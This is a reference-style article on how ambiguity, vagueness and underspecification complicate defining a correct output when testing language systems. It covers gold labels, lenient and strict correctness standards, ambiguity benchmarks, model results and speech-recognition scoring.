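# Ambiguous input and the problem of defining a correct output when testing language systems

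## What a test assumes about the correct output

A language system is a computer program that responds to written or spoken language with an answer, a translation, a transcript, a label or an action. Developers test language systems much as they test other software, by supplying an input and comparing the output with one they already hold to be correct. This method works when one correct output exists and people agree on what it is, but natural language often doesn't meet that condition. A sentence may have more than one reading, or interpretation that a competent listener could reasonably adopt in the context, and each reading may call for a different output. An instruction may leave out a detail that the listener needs. Careful people may disagree over whether a word such as "toxic" fits a given remark. In such cases, several outputs may be correct, or there may be none that everyone accepts.

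People who build tests for large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text after training on very large bodies of writing, must deal with both expressions that have several meanings and the difficulty of knowing a program's right output. Philosophers have written about the first problem since Aristotle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) recounts, and software engineers have worked on the second since the late 1970s. The stakes are highest where a machine acts on speech, as in air traffic control, medicine and robotics. A system that acts on the wrong reading can injure someone, yet it will pass a test whose author stored that reading as the correct answer.

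### The parts of a test

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide every test into four parts: an input, the program under test, its output, and the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. Their running example is a small function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A tester runs it on 1900 and gets "false". To judge that result, the tester must know whether 1900 was a leap year. The calendar rule shows that it was not, because 1900 divides by 100 but not by 400, and anyone who doubts the verdict can look up the rule.

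An instruction in ordinary language may not determine a single correct output. Suppose a hospital ward uses a voice assistant that schedules doses and reminds the nurses when they are due. At three in the afternoon, a nurse tells it, "Give the second dose at eight." The patient had the first dose at noon, and the chart gives no interval between doses, so "eight" could mean this evening or tomorrow morning.

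A developer who turns the nurse's sentence into a test item has to specify six things. The input is the sentence itself, as text or as a recording. The context is everything else that affects its meaning, including the hour, the chart and the habits of the ward. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) counts database contents, device states and sensor readings among the stimuli of a test, as well as typed input, so an item that stores only the sentence leaves out part of the test. The reference answer is the output that the developer stores as correct, say "8 pm". The comparison rule determines whether an output matches the reference answer. A rule that requires an exact character match would reject "20:00", but a looser rule would accept it. The score is a number calculated from the matches, and the pass threshold is the minimum score needed to pass.

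NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, describes open-ended evaluations as having many possible correct responses. It recommends grading these with a rubric that sets explicit criteria for each level of quality, and it allows an LLM judge, a language model that grades in place of people. It also tells evaluators to match the summary figure to their purpose, using mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk.

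Many test items nonetheless have only one stored answer, so the developer's choice between evening and morning affects every later step. Suppose a suite has 200 items, 12 of them ambiguous in the same way as the nurse's sentence, and a pass mark of 95 per cent. A system that chooses the other reading on all 12 and gets the rest right scores 94 per cent and fails. Another system that guesses just as often but happens to make the same guesses as the developer scores 100 per cent.

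### The oracle problem and the gold label

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In a 1981 passage quoted by DevelopSense, a website on software testing, he described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, which could be tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of requirements. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining such a mechanism. For most large programs, nobody has a list of correct outputs, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

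Barr and colleagues define an oracle D as a partial function from observed behaviours to true or false, meaning that it returns a verdict on some behaviours and none on others. They also define a "ground truth" oracle G, which always gives the right answer but which no tester can know outside trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) implies G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) implies D(a)). An unsound oracle produces what *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a miss, where the tester believes that a faulty program has passed. An incomplete one can produce a false alarm, where the tester believes that a program has failed when it behaved properly.

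This scheme assumes a single G, though it may be out of reach. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the assumption of a single ground truth unreasonable even for ordinary software, because building software is partly a social process and engineers may disagree about the expected result. The paper then sets the matter aside and lets the author of each code change decide. The nurse's sentence raises the same problem more sharply. More effort or money would help a tester find a right answer that is merely hard to compute, but it would not help them find a single right time for the second dose from the sentence and the chart, since neither determines one.

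Testers of language systems usually rely on a gold label, the single answer stored as correct for an item, which is often the majority vote of several people. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) calls such labelled data the most natural oracle for any software, but gives three reasons it works poorly for LLMs: their outputs are open-ended, one input may have several valid responses, and labellers may disagree about what is correct. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a label by checking how outputs change when the tester alters the input in a known way. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of labellers disagreeing, in which raters must say whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may answer no, hearing a fond name for a supporter of the Green Bay Packers football team, while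 a Dutch rater may answer yes, hearing a slur from the Second World War, so a majority vote would mostly reflect how many of the raters were American.

The difficulty remains when an LLM judge replaces the human raters. Mughal and Bilal distinguish the mechanism that computes a verdict from the source of the verdict's authority, which is whatever one would cite to defend it. An LLM judge is a mechanism, and it may apply a written specification, criteria that a person supplied, or only what the model absorbed in training. In their review of 83 studies that use LLMs to help test software, just over half of the oracles reach a verdict without any specification. If a judge marks "8 pm" correct with only the nurse's sentence to consult, its verdict is another guess about what the nurse meant.

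### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish two purposes of testing, verification and validation. In NASA's wording, verification shows that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in the intended environment. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a standard on AI testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction and adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use, the context and the organisation's particular needs.

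When an input is ambiguous, a system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the ward's requirement reads, "The assistant shall schedule each dose for the time that the clinician states," and a nurse asks for a dose at eight. Both 8 am and 8 pm meet the requirement, so the assistant passes verification whichever it chooses. If the nurse meant tomorrow morning and the assistant chose this evening, the patient gets the drug twelve hours early from a system that complied with its specification. Only a validation exercise that records what nurses mean, as well as what they say, would expose the fault. A gold label that an annotator inferred from the sentence alone can't replace that record, even though it is presented as what the user wanted, because it contains no information about the user beyond the sentence.

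### Ambiguity and four conditions that resemble it

When two annotators store different answers, or a system's output departs from the stored one, ambiguity is only one of the possible causes.

| Condition | What it is | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The input has two or more distinct readings, and the context does not settle which one the speaker means | "Give the second dose at eight." |
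| Vagueness | The meaning is known, but the boundary of its application is not | "Call me if her temperature is high." |
| Underspecification | The request leaves out information that the listener needs in order to act | "Give the second dose", with no time in the request or the chart |
| Annotator error | The person who writes the reference answer gets a clear input wrong | The order reads "20:00" and the annotator stores "8 am" |
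| Lack of knowledge | The input has one reading and a settled answer, and the system does not have it | The assistant does not know that "b.d." on a prescription means twice a day |

The five need different repairs. A second look at the order corrects the annotator, and a reference book or further training supplies the meaning of "b.d." The nurse can resolve the ambiguity with one word and complete the underspecified request by naming a time. Vagueness cannot be repaired this way, because even a perfect thermometer will not show whether 37.8 °C is "high"; someone has to stipulate a cut-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness describes such absolute borderline cases as questions that are impossible to answer, and gives the maximum height of a short man as an example.

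The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, but the *Ambiguity* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two. It says that "bat" definitely has two meanings, whereas a vague word can acceptably be made more precise in many ways. The second view is more useful for a tester, who can list the meanings of "bat" but not the possible cut-offs for "high". Some words are both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and which remains vague even after a reader has picked one of these.

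Ambiguity is harder to distinguish from underspecification, and the ward example is close to the boundary. A strict linguist could say that "eight" has one meaning and merely leaves out the half of the day, just as "my aunt" leaves out the side of the family without being ambiguous. *LHAW* (2026), a paper on long tasks for AI agents, makes a more practical distinction. A request is semantically ambiguous if each of its interpretations leads to a different but potentially complete answer, and underspecified if nobody can carry it out without the missing information. The nurse's sentence counts as ambiguous by this test because it can be read as two complete instructions, while "Give the second dose" is underspecified because it doesn't contain enough information to act on.

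Ambiguity and lack of knowledge can also look alike in a system's output, since either may make its answers vary between runs. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the interpretations an input permits from those a particular model can realise, which may be only a few of the many valid ones. An assistant that has only seen examples of evening rounds may answer "8 pm" without expressing any uncertainty, even though the sentence is still ambiguous.

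### A lenient standard and a strict one

Some notation helps state exactly what "correct" could mean for such an input. The notation is this reference's own, though half of it has a precedent. An input x in a context c has a set of readings, I(x,c), and each reading i has a set of right outputs, A_i.

- Under the lenient standard, an output is correct if it lies in the union of the sets A_i, that is, if it is right under at least one reading.
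- Under the strict standard, an output is correct if it lies in the intersection of the sets A_i, that is, if it is right under every reading.

The precedent for the lenient standard is Guerdan and colleagues' "valid response set," which contains every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation of a task's instructions.

When an input has only one reading, the two standards coincide. They still allow several correct outputs, because A_i may be large. For example, "8 pm", "20:00" and "eight this evening" all belong to the same set. A long list of acceptable answers therefore doesn't prove that the input is ambiguous. Ambiguity also doesn't always matter. If the nurse adds, "Will that be before noon tomorrow?", the answer "yes" is right under both readings, so it meets the strict standard.

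The original instruction can be read as *evening* or *morning*. Scheduling the dose for 8 pm is correct under the first reading and wrong under the second, so it meets only the lenient standard. The same is true of 8 am, with the readings reversed. If the assistant instead asks, "This evening or tomorrow morning?", that reply is correct under either reading, because the nurse is still in the room and the earlier time is five hours away. It therefore meets both standards, but only because the test's designer has agreed to count a question as an output.

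Under the lenient standard, a gold label of "8 pm" is sound but incomplete, because it accepts no wrong output but wrongly rejects 8 am. Under the strict standard, it is both unsound and incomplete, because it accepts a guess that is wrong under one of the readings and rejects the clarifying question, the only output that is right under both.

The lenient standard is too weak to use alone. It passes a system that schedules 8 pm today and, given the same words in the same circumstances tomorrow, schedules 8 am. It also depends heavily on who writes I(x,c). With some effort, a reader can find further meanings in the nurse's words, such as giving the dose to the patient in bed eight or giving it when the pain score reaches eight out of ten. Each added reading can only enlarge the union, so a designer who admits the pain reading passes an assistant that withholds the drug until the patient is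 in severe pain. The definition of a reading excludes interpretations that no competent listener would reasonably adopt, and the *Ambiguity* entry likewise admits only "legitimate" ones, because many signs could in principle bear almost any interpretation. But "reasonable" is vague, and the pain reading is not absurd on a ward where staff record pain scores every hour.

Extra readings distort the strict standard in the opposite direction, since each one can only shrink the intersection, sometimes until it is empty. "This evening or tomorrow morning?" is no longer right under every reading once the pain score is among them. The intersection can also be empty with just the two original readings. If the test accepts only a clock time, the question is excluded from both sets, leaving 8 pm in one and 8 am in the other, so no output can pass. Every system, careful or careless, then scores zero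 on the item, and the developer learns nothing about any of them.

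## How one written sentence comes to have several readings

Knowing where ambiguity comes from helps test designers avoid listing too few or too many readings, either of which would lead them to mark some outputs wrongly. Most ambiguity in written English arises when a word has several senses, a sentence has several possible structures, the scope of a word such as "not" or "many" is unclear, a pronoun or date could refer to more than one thing, or a writer implies something different from what the sentence literally means.

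### Sources of ambiguity in writing

"We reached the bank" can mean that we arrived at the side of a river or at a financial institution. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) compares it with "We reached the river bank", in which the added word rules out the second reading. Some words, called contranyms, have two opposite meanings. Howe and Yampolskiy (2021) list examples in *Impossibility of Unambiguous Communication as a Source of Failure in AI Systems*, including "dust", which can mean to add fine particles or to remove them. A kitchen robot told to dust the worktop could therefore wipe it clean or cover it with flour.

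The context can also give a word a second meaning. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) describes a benchmark that includes the request "List the ids of all students". The request has two readings only because the database holds both an admission number and a roll number for each student. A tester who reads the request without looking at the database could record one column as the correct answer and never notice the other.

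In structural ambiguity, grammar allows the same words to group in different ways. Another of Saparina and Lapata's examples is "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. A horror film that cost 5 million belongs in the results only on the second reading. Howe and Yampolskiy's instruction to a machine, "Eliminate the target with a bomb", may mean to attack someone who is carrying a bomb or to use a bomb in the attack.

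Sometimes a correct output must preserve both readings. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), a collection of material that strong translation systems fail to translate correctly, includes the Latin sentence "Ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris". The word "nunquam" (never) may belong with "you will return" or with "you will perish in war". The marking rule requires a translation that leaves open whether the person returns or dies, but most models produced a German sentence saying that the person will return safely. That translation would pass a test that accepted either reading, but it fails this one because it keeps only one.

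A sentence can have fewer plausible readings than its grammar allows. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" has two readings, because either of them may have the telescope. "The man saw the woman with the dress" has the same grammar but only one plausible reading, because people don't use dresses to see. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, therefore labelled sentences of this kind unambiguous, but noted that a story about a dress-shaped telescope would make the second reading plausible.

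The scope of a word such as "no", "not", "many" or "every" is the part of the sentence it applies to. Howe and Yampolskiy give the example "No student solved exactly two problems", which can mean either that no student's total was two or that there were exactly two problems that nobody solved. Suppose a class had five problems and every student solved the same four. The first reading is true and the second is false, so a test question about whether the sentence is true has no single correct answer.

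Reference is unclear when an expression could refer to more than one person, thing or time. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a nurse who "handed the doctor her phone". Nothing in the sentence shows whose phone it was, so a stored answer of "the nurse's" would be a guess. Other pronouns only look ambiguous. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", which Howe and Yampolskiy quote from a well-known test of common sense, "it" can only sensibly be the trophy, so a single stored answer is fair.

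Finally, a speaker may imply more than the words state. "When President Obama was elected, the market crashed" could be a remark about timing, but many listeners would take it to mean that the election caused the crash. A fact-checking system that judges only the timing may approve a sentence that misleads them.

### Ambiguity as a cause of disagreement

The last example comes from *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the first benchmark for testing whether language models recognise the different readings of a text. Each of the 1,645 items in its dataset, AmbiEnt, consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Earlier datasets for this task usually stored one label per item, but AmbiEnt stores every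 label that some plausible reading supports, with a rewritten sentence to make each of those readings explicit. In 35.2 per cent of the items, more than one label applies.

The team wrote or collected 142 of the items by hand. For the rest, they took existing items on which two annotators had disagreed, had a language model write similar ones, and kept those for which a classifier gave at least a 5 per cent probability to more than one label. Two linguistics students annotated each new item, and one of the researchers merged their work. The team deliberately sought ambiguous sentences, so the dataset's proportions do not describe ordinary text. From a sample of 100 ambiguous items, they estimated that the ambiguity came from implied meaning in 44.8 per cent of cases, word sense in 20.0 per cent, structure in 8.6 per cent, scope in 7.6 per cent and reference in 2.9 per cent.

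Liu and colleagues then tested whether ambiguity explains why annotators disagree. Nine crowdworkers gave each ambiguous item a single label, as in a conventional dataset, and later labelled rewrites that made the meaning explicit. Four of the items show the pattern.

| Premise and hypothesis | Votes on the original | Votes after each rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car." / The cat was not hit by a car. | 7 neutral, 2 contradicts | "I'm worried": 9 neutral. "I'm sorry to share": 9 contradicts |
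| "John and Anna are married." / They are not a couple. | 5 neutral, 4 contradicts | "both married": 7 neutral, 2 entails. "married to each other": 9 contradicts |
| A novel "has been banned in many schools." / It has not been banned in many schools. | 4 neutral, 5 contradicts | "many schools where" it is not banned: 9 neutral. "not the case" that many banned it: 9 contradicts |
| In March, a couple plan a wedding for "next December." / They plan it for next year. | 3 entails, 2 neutral, 4 contradicts | "December next year": 9 entails. "the coming December": 9 contradicts |

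The researchers summarised agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which measures how far a group of raters agrees beyond what chance would produce. For each item, one takes the share of all pairs of raters who chose the same label. Nine raters form 36 pairs, and if they split five to four, 16 of those pairs agree, or 44 per cent. Let P be the average of these shares over all items, and let P_e be the average that random choices would give if the raters used each label as often as they actually did. Then

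kappa = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. With three labels in equal use, P_e is one third, so a dataset in which every item split five to four would score 0.17. The ambiguous items in AmbiEnt scored 0.12. Once rewrites had made the meaning explicit, kappa rose to 0.67.

The workers mostly agreed about the rewritten sentences, which they would not have done if they had been careless or had held different ideas of what "contradicts" means. In a middle step of the experiment, they looked at the ambiguous sentence alone and marked which of several paraphrases were possible interpretations. They accepted the genuine ones 96.7 per cent of the time, which suggests that they could also see each other's readings. Someone who had voted "neutral" on the married couple could usually see the reading behind "contradicts" as well, but the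 form had allowed only one answer. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore a choice between readings that each worker would have accepted.

The evidence has limits. The workers were generous, since they also accepted 46.7 per cent of the distractors, paraphrases the team made by translating the sentence into Yoruba and back. The experiment covered only items that experts had already judged ambiguous, so it shows that ambiguity can cause this kind of disagreement but not how much of the disagreement in an ordinary dataset it causes. Some disagreement also remained after the rewriting. The result is still a serious problem for gold labels. On the item about the banned novel, one different vote would have changed the majority label, although nobody had made a mistake.

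### Factual questions with several answers

Factual questions can be ambiguous too. In 2020, Min and colleagues took 14,042 questions from Natural Questions, an existing question-answering benchmark, and had annotators look for every plausible answer and rewrite the question to fit each one. More than half of the questions were ambiguous. The resulting task, AmbigQA, remains a standard test.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sort this kind of ambiguity by its source. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions of the story, and "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" depends on whether the person asking is in the United States or Britain. The person asking has one version or country in mind but doesn't mention it, perhaps without knowing there are others. No word in either question has two dictionary senses. Each reading has a complete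 answer, so these questions count as ambiguous, not underspecified. If a benchmark stores only the 1982 actress as the answer, it marks a system wrong for correctly naming the one from 1999.

An ambiguous question often has more than two readings. In Su and Cardie's random sample of 1,000 AmbigQA items, 575 were ambiguous, and these split into 2,460 more specific questions, or about 4.3 each. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) uses a different selection of 1,142 queries from the same dataset, which average 3.2 interpretations each.

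### How well models recognise and list readings

In tests published up to late 2026, language models often detected ambiguity when asked about it, but they also classified clear sentences as ambiguous. General-purpose models were poor at listing the possible readings.

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, to write out the readings of ambiguous AmbiEnt items and give the label that follows from each. Crowdworkers judged its answers correct on 32 per cent of a sample of 50 items. The dataset's own rewrites passed a similar check 89.7 per cent of the time. The 32 per cent may overstate GPT-4's ability, because models sometimes passed by repeating the sentence and adding the hypothesis or its denial, without identifying which words were ambiguous.

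GPT-4 scored 63.0 per cent on a true-or-false test about the possible meanings of sentences, where guessing would give 50. Its answers also contradicted one another. For 76 per cent of the pairs of readings, it answered "true" to all four statements that the sentence may mean the first, may mean the second, can only mean the first and can only mean the second.

In 2025, Karamolegkou and colleagues made the recognition task harder by changing single words in 40 ambiguous sentences. This produced 1,529 variants, of which 671 were ambiguous. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps both readings, while replacing it with "book" leaves only one. They then asked four small open models, of about 7 billion parameters each, whether each sentence was ambiguous. Average accuracy ranged from 36.0 to 52.5 per cent on sentences with structural ambiguity and from 26.8 to 49.1 per cent on those with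 ambiguous words, so most scores were below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Gemma scored highest on structural ambiguity, but it answered "yes" to almost everything, which helped its score because about half the sentences in the set were ambiguous.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the models' internal activations. It separated ambiguous sentences from clear ones with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers took this as evidence that the models have information about ambiguity that they don't use in their answers. But the probe was applied to only 142 variants of the telescope sentence, so it may have learned only to tell optical instruments from other objects.

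Larger models are better at recognising ambiguity. Su and Cardie asked ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge whether questions from AmbigQA were ambiguous. Most flagged 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions, but they were noticeably less accurate on the clear ones, many of which they also flagged. GPT-4 had the opposite bias. It judged about 90 per cent of the clear questions correctly but at most 27 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers asked the models the questions without mentioning ambiguity, the models almost always answered directly.

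Newer models score higher on narrower tasks. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each business task and required models to name exactly three types. Of the types that GPT-5.1 named, 87.8 per cent were correct, compared with 92.2 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Because the number was fixed at three, the models did not have to decide whether the text was ambiguous at all, which is the decision that matters most in practice. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) tested models in their basic configurations on health queries with ambiguous patient context, and measured accuracies of 81.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 88.3 for GPT-5.5 and 89.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

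Language models often fail to list every reading of an ambiguous question. Saparina and Lapata gave models ambiguous questions about databases, with an average of 2.3 correct answers each, and told them to look for different interpretations and write a database query for each. They then ran the queries and compared the results with the stored ones. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, found every reading for 16.0 per cent of the questions at its highest reasoning effort and 8.4 per cent at its lowest. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 14.5 per cent. On average, each model found about half of the readings, which means one reading for most questions.

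Difficulty in writing database queries can't explain these scores. GPT-5.4 answered 82 per cent of the clear questions correctly. If writing queries were its only difficulty, and its errors were independent, it would have found both readings of a two-reading question about two-thirds of the time. Saparina and Lapata also asked a small model each question ten times without mentioning ambiguity, and its answers never covered all the readings of any question.

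Training made a large difference. Saparina and Lapata rewarded a model of only 4 billion parameters for covering all the stored answers to ambiguous questions and for avoiding extra answers to clear ones. The model then found every reading for 74.1 per cent of the ambiguous questions, and for 49.1 per cent on a second set of databases that it had not seen in training. The weak results of the larger models may therefore be due more to what their developers trained them to do than to any fixed limit, and models released since March may do better. However, on questions about a passage of text, most of the small model's answers to clear questions were spurious.

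Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAD*, found a similar gap between choosing a reading and producing one. Their items combine a text, a picture and a sound, which together leave only one possible answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly on 90.4 per cent of the items when given a list of options. Without the list, it was right on 18.4 per cent, while people were right on 88.4 per cent. Two other models graded the free answers, and strict grading may explain some of the drop. But the size of the drop suggests that the options gave the model readings it would not have found on its own.

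*What Is a Clarification?* found that larger and more capable models tend to produce more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question, but a designer can't yet rely on a model to list them all.

### Why a full list of readings is rarely available

Experts who use formal grammars get far too many readings from them. Koller and Thater (2010) show this in *Computing Relative Normal Forms in Regular Tree Languages* with the sentence "every student did not read a book". The words "every", "not" and "a" each have a scope, and any of these scopes can contain the others, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, each with its own logical reading. One reading is that no student read any book, and another is that there is some book that not every student read. Ten such words could have up to 3,628,800 orders, although grammar usually rules some out.

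Long sentences in real text can have hundreds of thousands of readings. In *Regular Tree Grammars as a Formalism for Scope Underspecification*, Koller, Regneri and Thater (2008) worked with the Rondane Treebank, a collection of sentences with grammatical analyses. According to Liu and colleagues, they found that 5 per cent of the sentences had at least 650,000 possible readings when every order of scope was counted. Koller and Thater put the average for the treebank at about 5 billion, which must be due to a small number of extreme sentences. Nobody can write a reference answer for each of these readings, or even read them all.

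A competent listener would adopt only a few of these analyses, so most are not readings in the sense used here. Finding those few is difficult. Koller and Thater wrote in 2010 that no satisfactory method existed for picking out the meaning a speaker intended. As a partial substitute, their program keeps only the "weakest" readings, those that don't imply any of the others. This cut the average in their test from about three million readings per sentence to 4.5. The weakest readings capture information that is safe to assume whichever meaning the speaker intended, which is similar to the idea behind the strict standard. But the method handles only scope, not the ambiguity in "bank" or "I'm afraid", and the remaining readings may be too weak to act on.

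Human annotators produce shorter and more sensible lists, but these are often incomplete. The researchers who checked AmbiEnt could add readings that both linguistics students had missed. Liu and colleagues used a classifier to look for ambiguity in 200 political claims. It flagged 88.8 per cent of the claims that professional fact-checkers had described as ambiguous, but only 12.4 per cent of its flags matched the fact-checkers' notes. Many of the others turned out to be real ambiguities that the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned. Some questions also have too many readings to list conveniently. Saparina and Lapata report that about 7 per cent of AmbigQA questions have more than five, and that one has 41.

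If a list lacks a reading, the lenient standard can reject a right output and the strict standard can accept a wrong one, as can happen with a single gold label. One way to reduce this problem comes from AmbiEnt, whose annotators recorded only the meanings of a sentence that changed its label. A test designer can do the same by starting from the possible outputs and checking which ones a reasonable reading would support. For the nurse's instruction, the designer would look only for readings that change whether or when the patient gets the drug.

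## What speech adds: sound, stress and the transcript

When the nurse speaks to the ward's assistant, a speech recogniser may first turn the recording into a written transcript, which a language model then works from. Transcription can add or remove possible readings of the instruction. If the recogniser writes "fifteen" for a sound that could equally have been "fifty", the transcript gives the language model no sign of the ambiguity. The transcript can also omit the stress that showed a human listener what the nurse meant, which makes a clear spoken instruction ambiguous in writing.

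### From sound to words

Different words can sound the same, as "night" and "knight" do. In *C³*, Ma, Tao and Guo (2025) found that 7.05 per cent of the English words and 97.94 per cent of the Chinese characters in recorded conversations sounded the same as another that is written differently. The surrounding words usually show which one the speaker meant, but they often don't for a name or a number.

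Speech also lacks the spaces that separate written words. "A typical reaction" and "atypical reaction" can sound the same when a doctor talks quickly, but they have opposite meanings.

Noise and accent add further candidates for the correct transcript. In *asr_eval*, Sedukhin and Kostin (2026) show a clip with an unclear stretch near the start, which one recogniser transcribed as "Google play" and another as "Papa JPlay". The recognisers also disagreed about whether the last word was "edge", "beach" or "date". Human transcribers have similar trouble. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that they lack the background knowledge the speakers share, and that an unfamiliar accent may make the work even harder.

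### Word error rate

Testers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate. They align its transcript with a reference transcript and count the fewest changes that would turn one into the other. A change may be a substitution (S), a deletion (D) or an insertion (I). With N words in the reference, *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) gives the formula as

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

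Suppose a nurse says, "Give fifteen milligrams of morphine at eight tonight." The reference transcript has eight words, so any single-word error adds 12.5 percentage points to the word error rate.

| Transcript | Error | Word error rate | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give **um** fifteen milligrams of morphine at eight tonight" | 1 insertion | 12.5% | None |
| "Give **15** milligrams of morphine at eight tonight" | 1 substitution | 12.5% | None |
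| "Give **fifty** milligrams of morphine at eight tonight" | 1 substitution | 12.5% | More than three times the dose |
| "Give fifteen milligrams of morphine at eight" | 1 deletion | 12.5% | The time is ambiguous again |

An average over many sentences can therefore rank systems in the wrong order. Over 1,000 eight-word instructions, a recogniser that adds "um" to 100 of them has a word error rate of 1.25 per cent. One that gets the dose wrong in 50 has a rate of 0.63 per cent and looks twice as good. A misheard digit in an altitude on an aircraft radio would also count no more than an added "um".

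### Several correct transcripts

The second row of that table isn't really an error, because "15" and "fifteen" are equally good ways to write what the nurse said. *ETC-Bench* (Qian, Du and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,098 pairs of sentences that are written differently but can't be told apart by sound, covering 181 kinds of variation in 12 languages. In English, the pairs include "2 eggs" and "two eggs", and "Sara called" and "Sarah called". In Mandarin, the words for "he" and "she" sound the same but are written with different characters.

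Testers try to remove such differences with a normaliser, a program that rewrites both transcripts in a standard form before they are compared. Qian and colleagues gave normalisers each sentence of a pair separately and counted a success only if the two results were identical and kept the meaning. The five conventional set-ups they tried had average success rates of 3.7 to 9.4 per cent across the languages each supports. The best result in any single language was 40.9 per cent, for the English normaliser that comes with Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. In Hindi and Bengali, Whisper's general-purpose normaliser made some pairs match only by deleting marks that carry meaning. Language-model agents with written rules for each kind of variation did better, at up to 68.8 per cent overall, but the best of them reached only 49.0 per cent on words that sound alike.

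The Mandarin words for "he" and "she" sound the same, so it is fair to treat them as the same word when scoring a speech recogniser. But this scoring doesn't help a hospital that needs to know which patient the speaker meant.

Transcribers also have to decide whether to include hesitations, repetitions and false starts. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, compared two correct versions of the same recordings, a verbatim one that keeps these features and a clean one that omits them. Other studies compare different transcribers. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites figures for telephone calls from the Linguistic Data Consortium, an American organisation that produces speech collections. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) compares three transcribers, and *Quantification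 of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) examines African American English. The table gives the word error rate between two human transcripts, with one used as the reference.

| Recordings | Transcripts compared | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| American telephone calls | Very careful transcribers | 4.1–4.5% |
| American telephone calls | Quick transcribers | 9.6% |
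| German interviews | Three transcribers, in pairs | 7.8–9.5% |
| African American English | Several human versions | About 10–20% |
| TED talks | Verbatim and clean versions | 3.7% |
| Business meetings | Verbatim and clean versions | 12.1% |

Few of these differences are plain mistakes. Among the very careful transcribers, 95 per cent of the discrepancies were judgement calls about contractions, hesitations and rapid or difficult speech. In the German interviews, differences in capitalisation alone accounted for half a point to one point.

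The choice of transcriber also affects claims that machines match people. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) put the error rate of professional transcribers at 11.3 per cent on a set of calls between friends and relatives. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) used a different team on the same calls and got 6.8 per cent, mainly because its best transcript left out fewer words. A recogniser with an error rate of 9 per cent would be better than people by the first figure and worse by the second. Both figures depend on a reference transcript that other people made by ear.

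A developer can change a system's score by choosing a different reference transcript. Wagner and colleagues found that Whisper's word error rate on TED talks was 5.7 per cent with one of their two references and 7.3 per cent with the other. If the highest acceptable error rate were 6 per cent, Whisper would pass with the first reference and fail with the second. For African American English, a recogniser's score changed by 5 per cent depending on which human transcript was used.

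Wagner and colleagues propose a second measure, the content loss rate, which is the share of words in the clean reference that are missing from the system's transcript. Whisper lost 3.8 per cent of the content on TED talks whichever reference they used. This measure handles the morphine example better, because "um" would add nothing to the rate and "fifty" would still add 12.5 per cent. But they attribute the rest of the word error rate to style, which made up about 60 per cent of the total on the business meetings. That remainder includes every inserted word, harmless or not. If the recogniser wrote "Do not give fifteen milligrams of morphine at eight tonight", it would lose no content, and the added "Do not" would count as a difference of style even though it reverses the instruction.

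### Scoring against several references

Another solution is to accept more than one transcript. McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, scored recognisers against references in opposing styles and concluded that published word error rates probably overstate content errors by a large margin. According to Sedukhin and Kostin, this method gave lower error rates than any normalisation McNamara and colleagues tried.

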